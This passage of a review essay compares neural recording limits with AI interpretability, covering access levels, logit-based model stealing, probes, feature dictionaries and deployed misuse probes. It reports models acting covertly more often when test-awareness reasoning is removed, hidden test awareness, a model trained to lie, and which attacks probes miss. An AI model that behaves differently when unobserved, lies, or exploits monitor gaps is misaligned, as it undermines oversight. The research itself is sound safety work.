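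Nobody knows the true dynamics of either brain, so these tests support the predictions but not the recovered mechanism. It is also unclear whether electrical stimulation cuts the affected variables off from their past. In simulations, accuracy fell gradually as interventions became softer. Three simulated models of decision-making provided a stronger check: one had a point attractor, one a line attractor and one two competing stable states. The nonlinear model recovered all three, while the linear one merged the two stable states into one. Each simulation had two latent variables and ten channels, so the state was fully visible.

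### Choosing what to stimulate

An experiment has time for only a limited number of stimulations. Many researchers choose them at random, and Müller and colleagues cite the motor cortex study by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022) as an example. The alternative is active learning, in which a computer refits the model after each stimulation and picks the next one to reduce the remaining error.

Their benchmark compared such methods on the 100-unit networks described earlier, this time with every unit recorded. The table gives the number of stimulations each method needed to estimate the slow dynamics as well as random stimulation did after 1,000:

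| Method | Normal network | Mildly non-normal | Strongly non-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 25 | 25 | 19 |
| Hybrid | 16 | 24 | 42 |
| Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024 | 56 | 93 | 116 |
| Ogino and colleagues, 2026 | 116 | 199 | 313 |

Müller and colleagues devised the first two methods. Their hybrid method spreads stimulation evenly over all directions within the slow dynamics. The balanced method estimates which input of a given size drives each slow pattern most strongly, and uses these inputs equally often. In a non-normal network, these inputs can point in similar directions, and the network amplifies its response to them, so each stimulation provides more information.

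Most of the error in the strongly non-normal network was in the eigenvalues. The other methods often found the direction of a slow pattern but not its decay rate, which determines whether a circuit has an attractor. The estimated time constant could therefore still be wrong after hundreds of trials of random stimulation.

The balanced method needed about 190 stimulations to reach a set accuracy for the full connectivity, compared with 73 to 88 for the other methods. When the researchers made the networks nonlinear, the hybrid method learned faster, and no linear model could predict the strongly non-normal version well.

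### Which claims each addition supports

The ladder of claims looks different once these additions are available, because they help with different rungs:

| Addition | State | Dynamics and attractors | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram | Not enough alone | Not enough alone, since gains matter | Gives the connections, but not their full effect |
| Wiring and a small recording | Recovered in simulations | Recovered in simulations | Known beforehand |
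| Wiring and a task | Cell responses largely right in the fly | Several solutions can remain | Known beforehand |
| Stimulation | Helps if the recording reveals the state | Rules out many alternatives, but not every chain | Between latent variables, not neurons |

Models rarely need wiring information to predict a circuit's ordinary activity, but they do need it to predict how the circuit responds to perturbation. Even crude rules about wiring improved those predictions more than a closer fit to the recorded activity did.

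Network A shows why wiring and stimulation work better together. With the wiring known, a recording of unit 1 left two candidate networks. A single pulse to unit 1 at rest distinguishes them, since half of the pulse remains after one step in network A and 0.8 of it in the other. Without the wiring, the pulse and the recording would reveal how much activity each unit keeps from one step to the next and that unit 1 has no connection to unit 2. They would not reveal the strength of the connection from unit 2 to unit 1, because a strong connection from a weakly active unit produces the same recording as a weak connection from a strongly active one.

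## How much of an AI model can be observed, and by whom

Wiring diagrams and light stimulation give neuroscientists only part of what anyone with an AI model's weights already has. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (Olah, 2021) lists the advantages of studying artificial networks instead of brains, which suggest that most of the problems described so far need not arise in AI models. They do arise for people who see only a model's outputs, and for some who could see everything but analyse only part of it.

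### The case for full access

A researcher with the weights can record how every unit responds to as many inputs as they like, often millions. The recordings contain no noise, and the researcher can return later to record more from the same units, which will not have changed. Weights are also more informative than a wiring diagram, because they give the sign and strength of every connection. Olah adds that researchers can easily silence a unit, set it to a chosen value or edit its connections, and that different groups can study the same network. Neuroscientists who read about an interesting neuron in another laboratory's animal cannot record it themselves.

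Artificial networks can also have far fewer distinct parts than brains, because an image network applies the same weights at every location in the image. The early layers of InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier, have about 1,000 distinct units, while the first visual area of the human cortex has about 150 million neurons. Language models similarly reuse their weights at every position in a text.

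This access removes the cause of the errors described in earlier sections. A researcher who has the weights does not need to estimate the connectivity matrix by regression, so unrecorded common input cannot create false connections. Das and Fiete found false connections even with every neuron recorded, but those also came from fitting a model to activity, which is unnecessary when the weights are known. A dispute like the one over the line attractor in the hypothalamus would also be much easier to settle. The researcher could start the network from the same state many times, push it along a different pattern of activity each time, and see which pushes have lasting effects.

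Developers don't need to save a language model's activations while it is running, because they can reproduce them later by running the same version of the model over the saved conversation. The activations depend only on the model's weights and the tokens (words or parts of words) it has read and written so far, so the results match apart from small rounding differences.

### What complete records leave open

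Anyone with a model's weights can compute its output exactly, but only by repeating the whole calculation, and a useful explanation has to be much shorter. Sussillo and Barak knew every weight in their three-bit memory network but still needed a numerical search to learn how it worked. Olah acknowledges that reading an algorithm from the weights is tricky, although in principle they contain everything needed.

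This is a good reason to borrow methods from neuroscience even when no data are missing. Much interpretability research assumes that a network's basic parts are features, roughly meaningful patterns of activity, and tries to trace how the weights connect them into circuits. Representation engineering is inspired by a school of neuroscience that explains behaviour through the activity of whole populations of neurons. Researchers who use it look for patterns spread over many units and change them to see how the model's behaviour responds, without first tracing the connections. Researchers using either approach still have to work out which patterns matter.

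Simplifying the description of a fully observed model can also make the observation partial again. Reducing thousands of activations to the few strongest patterns risks finding a false line attractor, as in the fully recorded chain of Qian and colleagues. Reading a single layer at a single token is also partial observation, because later layers can draw on activations from earlier tokens as well. But a researcher with access to the full model, unlike a neuroscientist, can check the simplified account against it.

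A detailed record also does not show which internal signals affect the output. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues tested this in *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), using yes-or-no questions about short passages. They removed one sentence at a time and measured how much the odds of each answer changed. They also recorded attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier token. Attention was very similar in the five open models they compared, with one model's attention typically explaining about 90 percent of the variation in another's. But attention explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much removing a sentence changed the odds.

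In this test, simply removing a sentence from the input was more informative about causes than a detailed record of the model's attention. The comparison favours removal, because Chlenski and colleagues also used its effect as the standard for judging attention. It also concerns which parts of the input matter, not how the model processes them. Still, a researcher who took strong attention to a sentence as evidence of its influence would often have been wrong.

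### Levels of access in 2026

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three levels of access. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, which is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations. White-box access includes all activations and the ability to retrain the model. In practice, access depends mostly on who the observer is:

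| Observer | Can usually record | Can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights and all activations | Anything |
| User of an open-weight model | Weights and all activations of that model | Anything in their own copy |
| Outside evaluator | Text, often with the chain of thought | Prompts, and sometimes which safeguards are active |
| Customer | Text, sometimes with some token probabilities | Prompts |

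**Developers** can record everything, but their routine monitoring seems to rely mainly on text. In a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of AI companies by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described a system that monitors its internal coding agents by reading their full conversations, including chains of thought and tool use. Another company reported that it logs all inputs and outputs from internal use for at least 30 days and checks them for abnormal activity. The survey's question about logging did not cover activations.

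Storage may be one reason to keep only text. In a model with 80 layers, saving one list of 8,192 activations per layer takes about 1.3 megabytes for each token, while the token itself takes a few bytes. A developer who keeps the text and the exact version of the model loses little, because they can recompute the activations later. But a monitor that reads only text may still miss something while the model is running.

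Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model suggest how much an observer can miss by reading only a model's text. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that the model's text showed awareness of being tested in 0.8 percent of cases, while probes and a tool that translates activations into words found unspoken signs of this awareness in 6.5 percent. These methods can make mistakes, so the 6.5 percent figure is an estimate.

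**Users of open-weight models** have the same technical access as developers to the models they download, but many want to understand closed models. Chlenski and colleagues examined how well one model can substitute for another. For typical pairs of one open and one closed model, the open model explained 67 percent of the variation in the odds the closed model gave to each answer, but only 40 percent of the variation in the effect of removing a sentence.

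Even the 67 percent is partly due to both models often answering correctly. For Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, the figure was 66 percent over all questions, but 42 and 35 percent when the questions were split into two groups by correct answer. When both models answered correctly, they could agree more closely on which sentences mattered than on how confident they were. These comparisons cover only a few classification tasks, and nobody outside the companies could compare the closed models' internal mechanisms.

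**Outside evaluators** mostly receive black-box access before a model's release. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compiled the access arrangements at eight companies. OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai had given at least some testers a version with neither safety filters nor training to refuse harmful requests, while Google DeepMind had switched off only the filters. The longest period of continuous access was two to three weeks at OpenAI, three to five at Google DeepMind and more than five at xAI. The institute lists no access to activations for any of the eight. According to Charnock and colleagues, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

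Access became broader in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which evaluated risks from AI agents inside companies. They also shared the models' raw chains of thought and non-public information about capabilities and monitoring. The companies could withhold information from publication, and any of them could have left the project without the public knowing. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, reading a chain of thought is still black-box access, because the chain of thought is text that the model produces.

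Anyone who can edit a model's written reasoning can run an experiment that ordinary users cannot. Apollo Research and OpenAI altered the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate from 13.2 to 24.2 percent, and adding such passages lowered it from 24.5 to 18.6 percent. Editing the reasoning is a perturbation, like stimulating neurons, and it provides causal evidence, which reading the reasoning alone cannot provide.

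Apollo Research wants evaluators to receive activations too, along with any tool that a company's own staff used to alter them. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions activations as an example of adequate access. The Future of Life Institute applies this example to independent outside evaluators, while Apollo Research applies it to evaluators inside the company. Charnock and colleagues say that the code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice.

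According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, companies withhold their models' internal computations because access could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes running the model on secure hardware, with a standard interface that would give evaluators analytical signals without revealing the weights.

Customers see the least of a model. Chlenski and colleagues had to exclude the Claude and GPT-5 families from their comparison because these models' services provided no token probabilities. Some other services do provide them, and they contain more information about a model's interior than one might expect.

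### What outputs reveal

The last step of a language model turns a list of internal activations, h, into a score for every token in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

The model then converts the scores z into probabilities. There are d activations in h, where d is the model's width, and the matrix W has one row for each token and d columns. A vocabulary usually contains many more than d tokens, so the scores cannot vary independently.

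Suppose a model has only four tokens and a width of two, and W has rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The third score is always the sum of the first two, and the fourth is the first minus the second. If two prompts produce the scores (2, 1, 3, 1) and (0, 1, 1, −1), the scores for any other prompt are a weighted sum of these two lists. An observer who saw enough prompts could conclude from the scores alone that the width is two.

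Scores from many prompts form a matrix Z = WH, where each column of H contains the activations for one prompt. The rank of Z is at most d, and it equals d if W has rank d and the prompts are varied enough. As with linear networks, the scores determine W only up to a change of coordinates, because replacing W with WT⁻¹ and h with Th leaves the scores unchanged for any invertible matrix T.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this structure to study two commercial OpenAI models, ada and babbage. For less than $20, they recovered W up to this ambiguity for both models and found that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for less than $200. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make such recovery harder.

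For a width of 2,048, T has about 4.2 million entries, which the scores don't determine. Many models scale h to a fixed length before the last step, which in principle restricts T to rotations and reflections and halves the number of free parameters. Carlini and colleagues also tested their method on six open models, and for five of them it gave the width to within one dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively used only that many dimensions. Outputs reveal only the dimensions that a model uses, much as one experiment on a linear system reveals only its visible subspace.

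Restricting access has made recovery less accurate and more expensive, but not impossible. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that most commercial services now provide at most the probability of the token the model produced. Using only these probabilities, they estimated the widths of 32 open models with an average error of 23 percent, and got four exactly right. By adding response times, they also estimated the number of layers and the total number of weights, with average errors of about 53 percent for models with at least three billion weights. The method needed more than 200 billion tokens for such models.

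### Below the last layer

None of this reveals how a model computes h. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) uses a small artificial network to show how much outputs can leave undetermined. Inputs to the layer before the last step used only eight of its 64 dimensions, so changing how the layer would respond to the other 56 had no effect on any output. An observer therefore could not recover 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in the layer's first matrix, however many outputs they collected.

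The outputs also did not determine how many units the layer contained. Khilar added two units with identical inputs and opposite effects on the next step, so they always cancelled out. The layer then had 34 units instead of 32, but the network produced the same outputs. This ambiguity remains whatever inputs are chosen, whereas the large share of free weights depends on the inputs. A real language model probably covers many more dimensions than Khilar's network, and nobody has proved a comparable result for a realistic model.

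### Sequences of outputs

Outputs over many steps contain information that a single step lacks. In network A, for example, two readings of unit 1 revealed unit 2. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, study this with a large matrix of scores. Each row corresponds to a history, which is text already given to the model. Each column corresponds to a possible continuation and a token that might follow it, and the entry is that token's score. The matrix plays the same role as the Hankel matrix of a linear system.

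They proved that this matrix has a rank of at most d, for histories of every length, exactly when a recurrent network with d state variables can produce the same distribution of texts. The network computes its scores and then updates its state:

scores = C(t) x(t)

x(t+1) = M(k, t) x(t)

Here k is the token chosen at step t. The update is linear, but the matrix M depends on the token and position. The state x is a compressed history containing everything needed to continue the text.

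Real models fit this description only approximately. Golowich and colleagues tested five open models with one to seven billion weights, using up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 continuations. The matrix's singular values, or pattern strengths, fell off roughly as

i^(−α)

where i is a pattern's position in order of strength. For most matrices α was slightly above ½. It was 0.54 for OLMo-7b, compared with 0.37 for a smaller model from the same family before training.

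If the exponent is above ½, a fixed number of patterns gives a fixed relative accuracy however large the matrix becomes, whereas below ½ the required number grows with the matrix. The measured exponents are slightly above ½, which suggests that a finite recurrent network could approximate even the full matrix of all texts, although no one can compute that matrix directly. Because the exponents are so close to ½, the network might have to be very large.

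Four of these models are transformers, which use the activations of earlier tokens directly, while the fifth, Mamba, carries a recurrent state forward. If both kinds of model have approximately low-rank outputs, low rank can't show which mechanism produced the text. The result therefore does not mean that these models are recurrent inside.

In a follow-up paper, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) studied whether an observer could learn the equivalent recurrent network. They proved that an efficient algorithm can approximate any model whose matrix is close enough to low rank, given the full list of scores for texts of the observer's choice. Text samples alone would not be enough in general, because even models of rank 2 can encode problems that researchers believe to be computationally intractable.

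The proof requires the error to shrink much faster as the rank increases than it does in practice. For OLMo2-1b, the error was roughly proportional to the rank to the power −0.1, so halving the error would take about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm learned enough from TinyStories-8M, a very small model, to write readable though odd children's stories. But even a perfect copy of a model's outputs would support only the weakest of the four claims, that one can predict the recorded activity.

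### Who faces a partial recording

Developers and users of open weights can record every unit, so missing units are a problem for them only if they choose to analyse a subset. The errors found with small latent variable models are the most relevant to them, because these occurred even with every unit recorded.

Customers and most outside evaluators can choose their inputs freely and repeat an experiment as often as their budget allows, but they record no internal units. Their situation is closer to that of control engineers in the 1960s than to that of neuroscientists, and the theorems about observability and visible subspaces describe it well. The warnings about false attractors also apply if they fit a small dynamical model to a system's outputs and use it to explain how the system remembers.

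An evaluator who receives some activations but not the weights would be in almost the same position as a neuroscientist. The interface proposed in *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* could put evaluators in this position. If it always exposed the same few layers or units, activity elsewhere in the model could lead evaluators to infer false connections from the recording. Letting evaluators change the selection between sessions would reduce this problem, as it did in simulations by Soudry and colleagues. Letting them alter activations as well would allow them to test whether a pattern they found affects the model's behaviour.

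## Experiments with probes and feature dictionaries in language models

A probe reads only a small part of a model's activations, usually one layer at certain token positions. A linear probe that predicts a single number also reads only one direction, meaning one weighted sum of the units. According to Barez and colleagues, probing research flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers catalogued many kinds of information in models' activations, such as grammatical categories and sentence length. It was less clear how much of this information the models used.

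Information can look absent when a probe is applied at poorly chosen token positions. In *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) had two language models navigate simple mazes, and trained probes to predict the move each model would choose if it stopped reasoning at a given token. In GPT-OSS-20B, a linear probe trained at random positions scored 66 percent at other random positions and 75 percent at positions where a separate readout of the activations gave the most weight to direction words. Guessing would give 25 percent. Moving the probe between layers 11 and 20 made hardly any difference. Probes trained on the punctuation at the ends of sentences worked well only on that punctuation.

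### A unit that the model does not use

Suppose two units each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and the model's answer equals the activity of unit 2. A probe that reads only unit 1 has a best-fit weight of 0.9 and explains 0.9², or 81 percent, of the answer's variance. But forcing unit 1 up or down does not change the answer. The probe gives unit 1 this weight because it omits unit 2, which is the same omitted-variable error that makes unobserved common input look like a connection between recorded neurons.

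Here, a probe that read both units would correctly give unit 1 a weight of zero. But researchers usually train probes to predict a property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, instead of the model's answer. Reading every unit doesn't remove the problem in that case. Suppose the property has a variance of 1, unit 1 equals the property plus noise with variance 0.1, and unit 2 equals the property plus independent noise with variance 0.4. The best linear probe gives unit 1 a weight of 0.74 and unit 2 a weight of 0.19. The probe favours unit 1 because unit 1 is less noisy, even if the model uses only unit 2.

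### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in a real probe. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, to judge factual statements incorrectly. They then examined a direction in its activations that separated true from false statements almost perfectly. This direction came from a method that Bürger and colleagues published in 2024.

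To find out what the direction consists of, they used a sparse autoencoder. This is a dictionary of directions, called features, that approximates any list of activations h as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is its strength. The dictionary had 16,384 features, but most had zero strength at any given moment. If w is the probe's direction, feature i contributes fᵢ(w·dᵢ) to the probe's score.

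Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features in two ways. One ranking used |w·dᵢ|, which measures how closely a feature matches the probe. The other used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in fᵢ would shift the model's preference between "True" and "False". The top 16 features in the two rankings had two in common, and the top 200 had 22, compared with about two expected by chance. The researchers then subtracted selected features from the activations, let the model finish its calculation, and counted how many answers changed:

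| Removed from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features that ranked high on both lists | 12% |
| 16 features closest to the probe | 6% |
| 16 features with the largest gradients | 5% |
| 16 features chosen by closeness and strength together | 18% |
| 16 random features | 1% |
| The whole probe direction | 18% |

Removing 54 features that ranked high on both lists changed 27 percent of the answers.

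Removing this probe's direction did affect the answers, unlike with the probe that reads unit 1. But the probe's weights alone could not show which features were responsible, because a feature can match the probe closely and still have little effect on the answers if it is rarely active. Removing such features mainly changed the probe's own score.

Removing features that affected the answers also did not make the model more honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the model's accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. These results come from one model, one layer and one dictionary, so the size of the gap may differ elsewhere.

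### Where a property can be read and where it matters

A property may also be readable in many layers but affect the output in only a few. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. In Chameleon-7B, they took the direction v that points from the average image token to the average text token, and removed it while the model answered questions that contained only text:

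h ← h − (h·v)v

Doing this at layer 5 alone lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about whether a described route returns to its start, and raised accuracy on logic questions by 5.6 points. Doing it at layer 20 hardly affected accuracy on the route questions.

Probes gave a much less precise location. A probe using every unit distinguished route questions from logic questions perfectly at all 32 layers, probably because the two tasks use different words. A probe using only the direction v averaged 94 percent over layers 0 to 6, 98 percent over layers 7 to 15, and 68 percent over the remaining layers. It reached 100 percent at layer 5, but its scores were too high throughout the first half of the model to have singled that layer out.

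Chameleon-7B answered fewer than half of the yes-or-no route questions correctly even before the change, so some of the drop may reflect answers in the wrong form rather than worse spatial reasoning. Its answers to the logic questions suggest that the model was not generally damaged.

A direction can also have a strong causal effect while being hard to read. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest causal effect distinguished the two kinds of question only 54 percent of the time, while random directions averaged 83 percent. A search for the most readable direction would have missed it. In one part of BAGEL, another model, a direction could be read with 73 percent accuracy, but removing it did not affect answers to spatial questions more than answers to other questions.

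Zhang and colleagues also found that a probe could predict from Emu3's activations, with 90 percent accuracy, whether a route ended ahead of or behind its start, while the model answered at most 18 percent of the route questions correctly. They conclude that Emu3 has the information but fails to use it. However, the probe was most accurate at the first layer, before the model had done much processing. The probe may therefore have computed the answer from the words in the prompt, rather than detecting an answer that Emu3 had already computed.

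How accurately a probe can read a concept and how much the model uses that concept can also diverge during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 concepts, such as parts of speech, through the training of two small models. Probes usually became steadily more accurate, but the model's prediction error was often most sensitive to the probe's directions early in training. This is only indirect evidence about use, because Wang and colleagues measured sensitivity with gradients, which poorly predicted the effect of removal in the truth-probe experiment.

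### Redundancy across units

A property can be readable in many places because the model stores it redundantly. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reported that many random subsets of a layer's units did about as well as the whole layer on various image tasks. In one network, a random 10 percent of the units reproduced the layer's pattern of similarities between images with a score above 90 percent. The amount of redundancy depended on the task and on how the network was trained.

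Experiments with language models also suggest that a small share of units can retain much of the information in the full set, although most tested chosen units instead of random ones. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) found that two or three well-chosen units of BERT, an older language model, performed nearly as well as the full set on all but one task after fine-tuning. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) shortened the lists of numbers that models use to represent whole texts. One model lost about 0.8 points when it kept 3.6 percent of its dimensions, while another lost about 13 points even when it kept 12.5 percent. *Hyperdimensional Probe* (2025) found redundancy across layers as well, with a few combinations of layers accounting for most of the structure in the second half of OLMo-2.

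Redundancy makes it harder to remove information about a property. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) deleted sets of directions that carried information about a prompt's language. Existing probes sometimes became less accurate, but newly trained probes still identified the language at least 99.7 percent of the time.

When many units carry the same property, it is easier to read, for much the same reason that a random sample of neurons can reveal the shape of a population's activity. The same redundancy makes mechanisms harder to identify. If a model averages ten such units, a probe can read the property from any of them, but silencing that unit changes the average by at most a tenth. An experimenter who sees such a small change could wrongly conclude that the model does not use the property.

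### What feature dictionaries leave out

A sparse autoencoder covers far more of a layer than a single probe does, and researchers don't have to decide in advance which property to look for. They train it to reconstruct the activations as accurately as possible while using few features at a time. They usually judge it by the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction explains, but this measure can be very misleading.

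Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on ten open models. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionaries explained 99.96 percent of the variance. But a few units in this model take enormous values at some tokens, so nearly all the variance lies along a single direction. With that direction left out of the score, the dictionaries failed to explain a third of the remaining variance. Across the models they tested, the unexplained share was between 12 and 33 percent.

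The arithmetic is simple. If one direction holds a share s of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

total unexplained ≈ (1 − s) × unexplained share of the rest

With s = 0.999, failing to explain 33 percent of the rest adds only 0.033 percent to the total. Low-variance patterns that barely affect the score may still matter. In the neural circuits described in earlier sections, choosing models by variance also discarded weak patterns that drove strong ones.

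The dominant direction also distorts estimates of which features are important. Researchers often rank features by how much worse the model predicts text when they remove each one. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no counterpart in a second dictionary that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

The reason is that many combinations of features can rebuild one dominant direction. For example, features with directions (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5) add up to (2, 0), so their sideways parts cancel. Removing the first leaves (1, −0.5), which has a sideways error that was not in the original activations. In the four models where Delisle and Tan checked, the sideways error alone caused 88 to 100 percent of the average damage. The features therefore looked important largely because of how the dictionary divided up the activations.

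Delisle and Tan avoided this by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards. In the affected models, between 73 and 99.5 percent of the top 50 features then reappeared in other runs, but only 44 to 68 percent of the features in whole dictionaries did. A substantial part of the remainder also stayed unexplained, although the unexplained part shrank by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B.

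Researchers often call what a feature dictionary leaves unexplained "dark matter", but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published figures for it measure different quantities and are not interchangeable. Even two figures for explained variance may not be comparable if one model's variance is mostly in a single direction. This applies to comparisons with the 65 percent or more that Anthropic reported for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024.

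Anything in the remainder is like an unobserved unit. If it influences the output, a regression from features to outputs will attribute its effect to the features that vary with it.

### Decomposing the weights

Activations record the results of a calculation, while the weights determine how it proceeds. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argue that dictionaries of activations are hard to relate to the mechanism because they replace the network's calculation with simpler functions of a different form. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits the weights instead. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum of very simple matrices:

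W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how much of the direction v is present in the incoming activations and writes that amount along the direction u. If none of v is present, the term adds nothing to the output. The method keeps whatever these terms leave out of W as an extra term, so that all the terms sum exactly to the original weights.

Many such sums are possible. The training procedure searches for one in which each input needs as few terms as possible. To test whether the other terms are unnecessary, it removes them wholly or partly, in combinations chosen to change the output most, and penalizes any change. This guards against the cancellation that made dictionary features look important, because removing only one of two terms that cancel each other changes the output.

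Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They traced how its parts interact when the model chooses between "his" and "her" or closes a bracket, and found that some operations are spread over several attention heads, which researchers often treat as separate components. They also edited the weights by hand, which changed the model's predictions about emotions in the way they expected.

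This is much closer to connectivity, the fourth rung of the ladder, than anything a probe provides. The weights were already known, but not which parts of them work together. The model is tiny, though. Beam, the model used for a recent production probe, has about 7,500 times as many weights.

### Probes in use

Companies that use probes to monitor their models mostly need to know whether a property is present, so they don't have to understand the underlying mechanism. But the probes must stay accurate on inputs unlike the training data.

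Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini. The table compares a simple linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, with the design they selected and with a language model that reads the text. They trained both probes without any long prompts:

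| Input | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |

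The averaging probe fails on long prompts because harmful tokens are diluted. If 900 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt are harmful, they have only a thousandth of the weight in the average. The selected probe averages within windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, but a longer prompt gives it more chances for a false alarm. Another design that relied on the highest scores caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82 percent of harmless ones.

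No probe was best on every kind of input, and the selected probe failed on almost half of the disguised attacks. When it handled the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8 percent to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the overall error was lower than for either alone.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer probe that keeps a memory of the conversation. The probe is a small recurrent network that reads Beam's activations at every token and was trained on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation. It detected 93.1 percent of harmful pieces in new test conversations, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, detected 72.7 percent. The researchers set both to flag at most 5 percent of harmless validation conversations. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained for this task, while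 Kimi K3 is a general-purpose model that had only a written policy.

With the same threshold, the probe did worse on isolated requests from another benchmark, where it caught 78.7 percent of the harmful ones and flagged 5.7 percent of the harmless ones. But it raised false alarms in only 0.56 percent of ordinary coding sessions, so new conditions do not always make a probe worse. Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. When attacks flagged by the probe are counted as blocked, the success rate falls from 8.27 to 0.56 percent. The attackers had no feedback from the probe, and could probably do better with it.

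### Which failures carry over from neuroscience

The failures found in neural recordings affect claims about where a property can be read in a language model and claims about how the model uses that property.

Unobserved units mainly weaken claims about mechanism. When several units or layers carry the same information, a probe can read a property accurately from a few of them, but this doesn't show which ones the model uses. Missing units usually don't affect the claim that a property can be read, since that claim concerns only the units the probe reads. They can undermine a claim that the property cannot be read, because a probe applied to the wrong tokens may miss information that is present elsewhere.

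Choosing the wrong kind of model affects both claims. A linear probe cannot decode a property that depends on whether two units agree, even if both are recorded perfectly. A more flexible probe can, but the probe may be making the comparison itself, rather than the network. Tests with new data and random labels help check whether a decoded property is real, but they give much less support to a claim about mechanism. In the simulated nerve cell, the gates were decoded accurately even though the inferred law of motion was wrong.

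Unobserved input has a less obvious counterpart in language models. Their input is normally recorded, but something relevant may stay constant in the examples used to train a probe. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built such a case with a secret bit, a 0 or 1 that models had to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The truth and the required answer are identical on trials with an ally and opposite on trials with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either.

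Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals. At the last layer, a truth probe trained only on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The truth and the required answer are opposites on rival trials, so the same probe scores 0.994 as a probe for the required answer. A probe trained on both kinds of trial identified the truth perfectly from the same activations. The first probe's score alone could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model had learned to hide the truth.

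The second probe had about twice as many training examples, so the added variety may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also stated the secret bit, and the probe may have read a retained copy of it. Neither detail affects the main point, because no amount of ally data could show which of the two labels a probe had learned.

This failure casts doubt even on the claim that a property can be read, because the probe may be reading something else. Good results on familiar data do not rule this out. In another of Jayabahu's tests, two probes for Llama-3.1-8B were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. The remedy is to vary whatever was constant, which resembles the second experiment that would have identified network B.

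New conditions can also undermine both claims, and they are the most serious problem for monitoring. Unlike the errors about mechanism, a loss of accuracy is easy to measure when labelled examples of the new conditions exist. But developers cannot collect examples of every future attack, so a probe's measured error rate applies only to the kinds of input it was tested on.

### Testing with interventions

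An objection to this comparison is that mistakes about how a model works should not last long in AI research, because anyone with the weights can test a suspected mechanism directly. Researchers can remove a direction from a model's activations with a line of code, and can repeat this for hundreds of directions.

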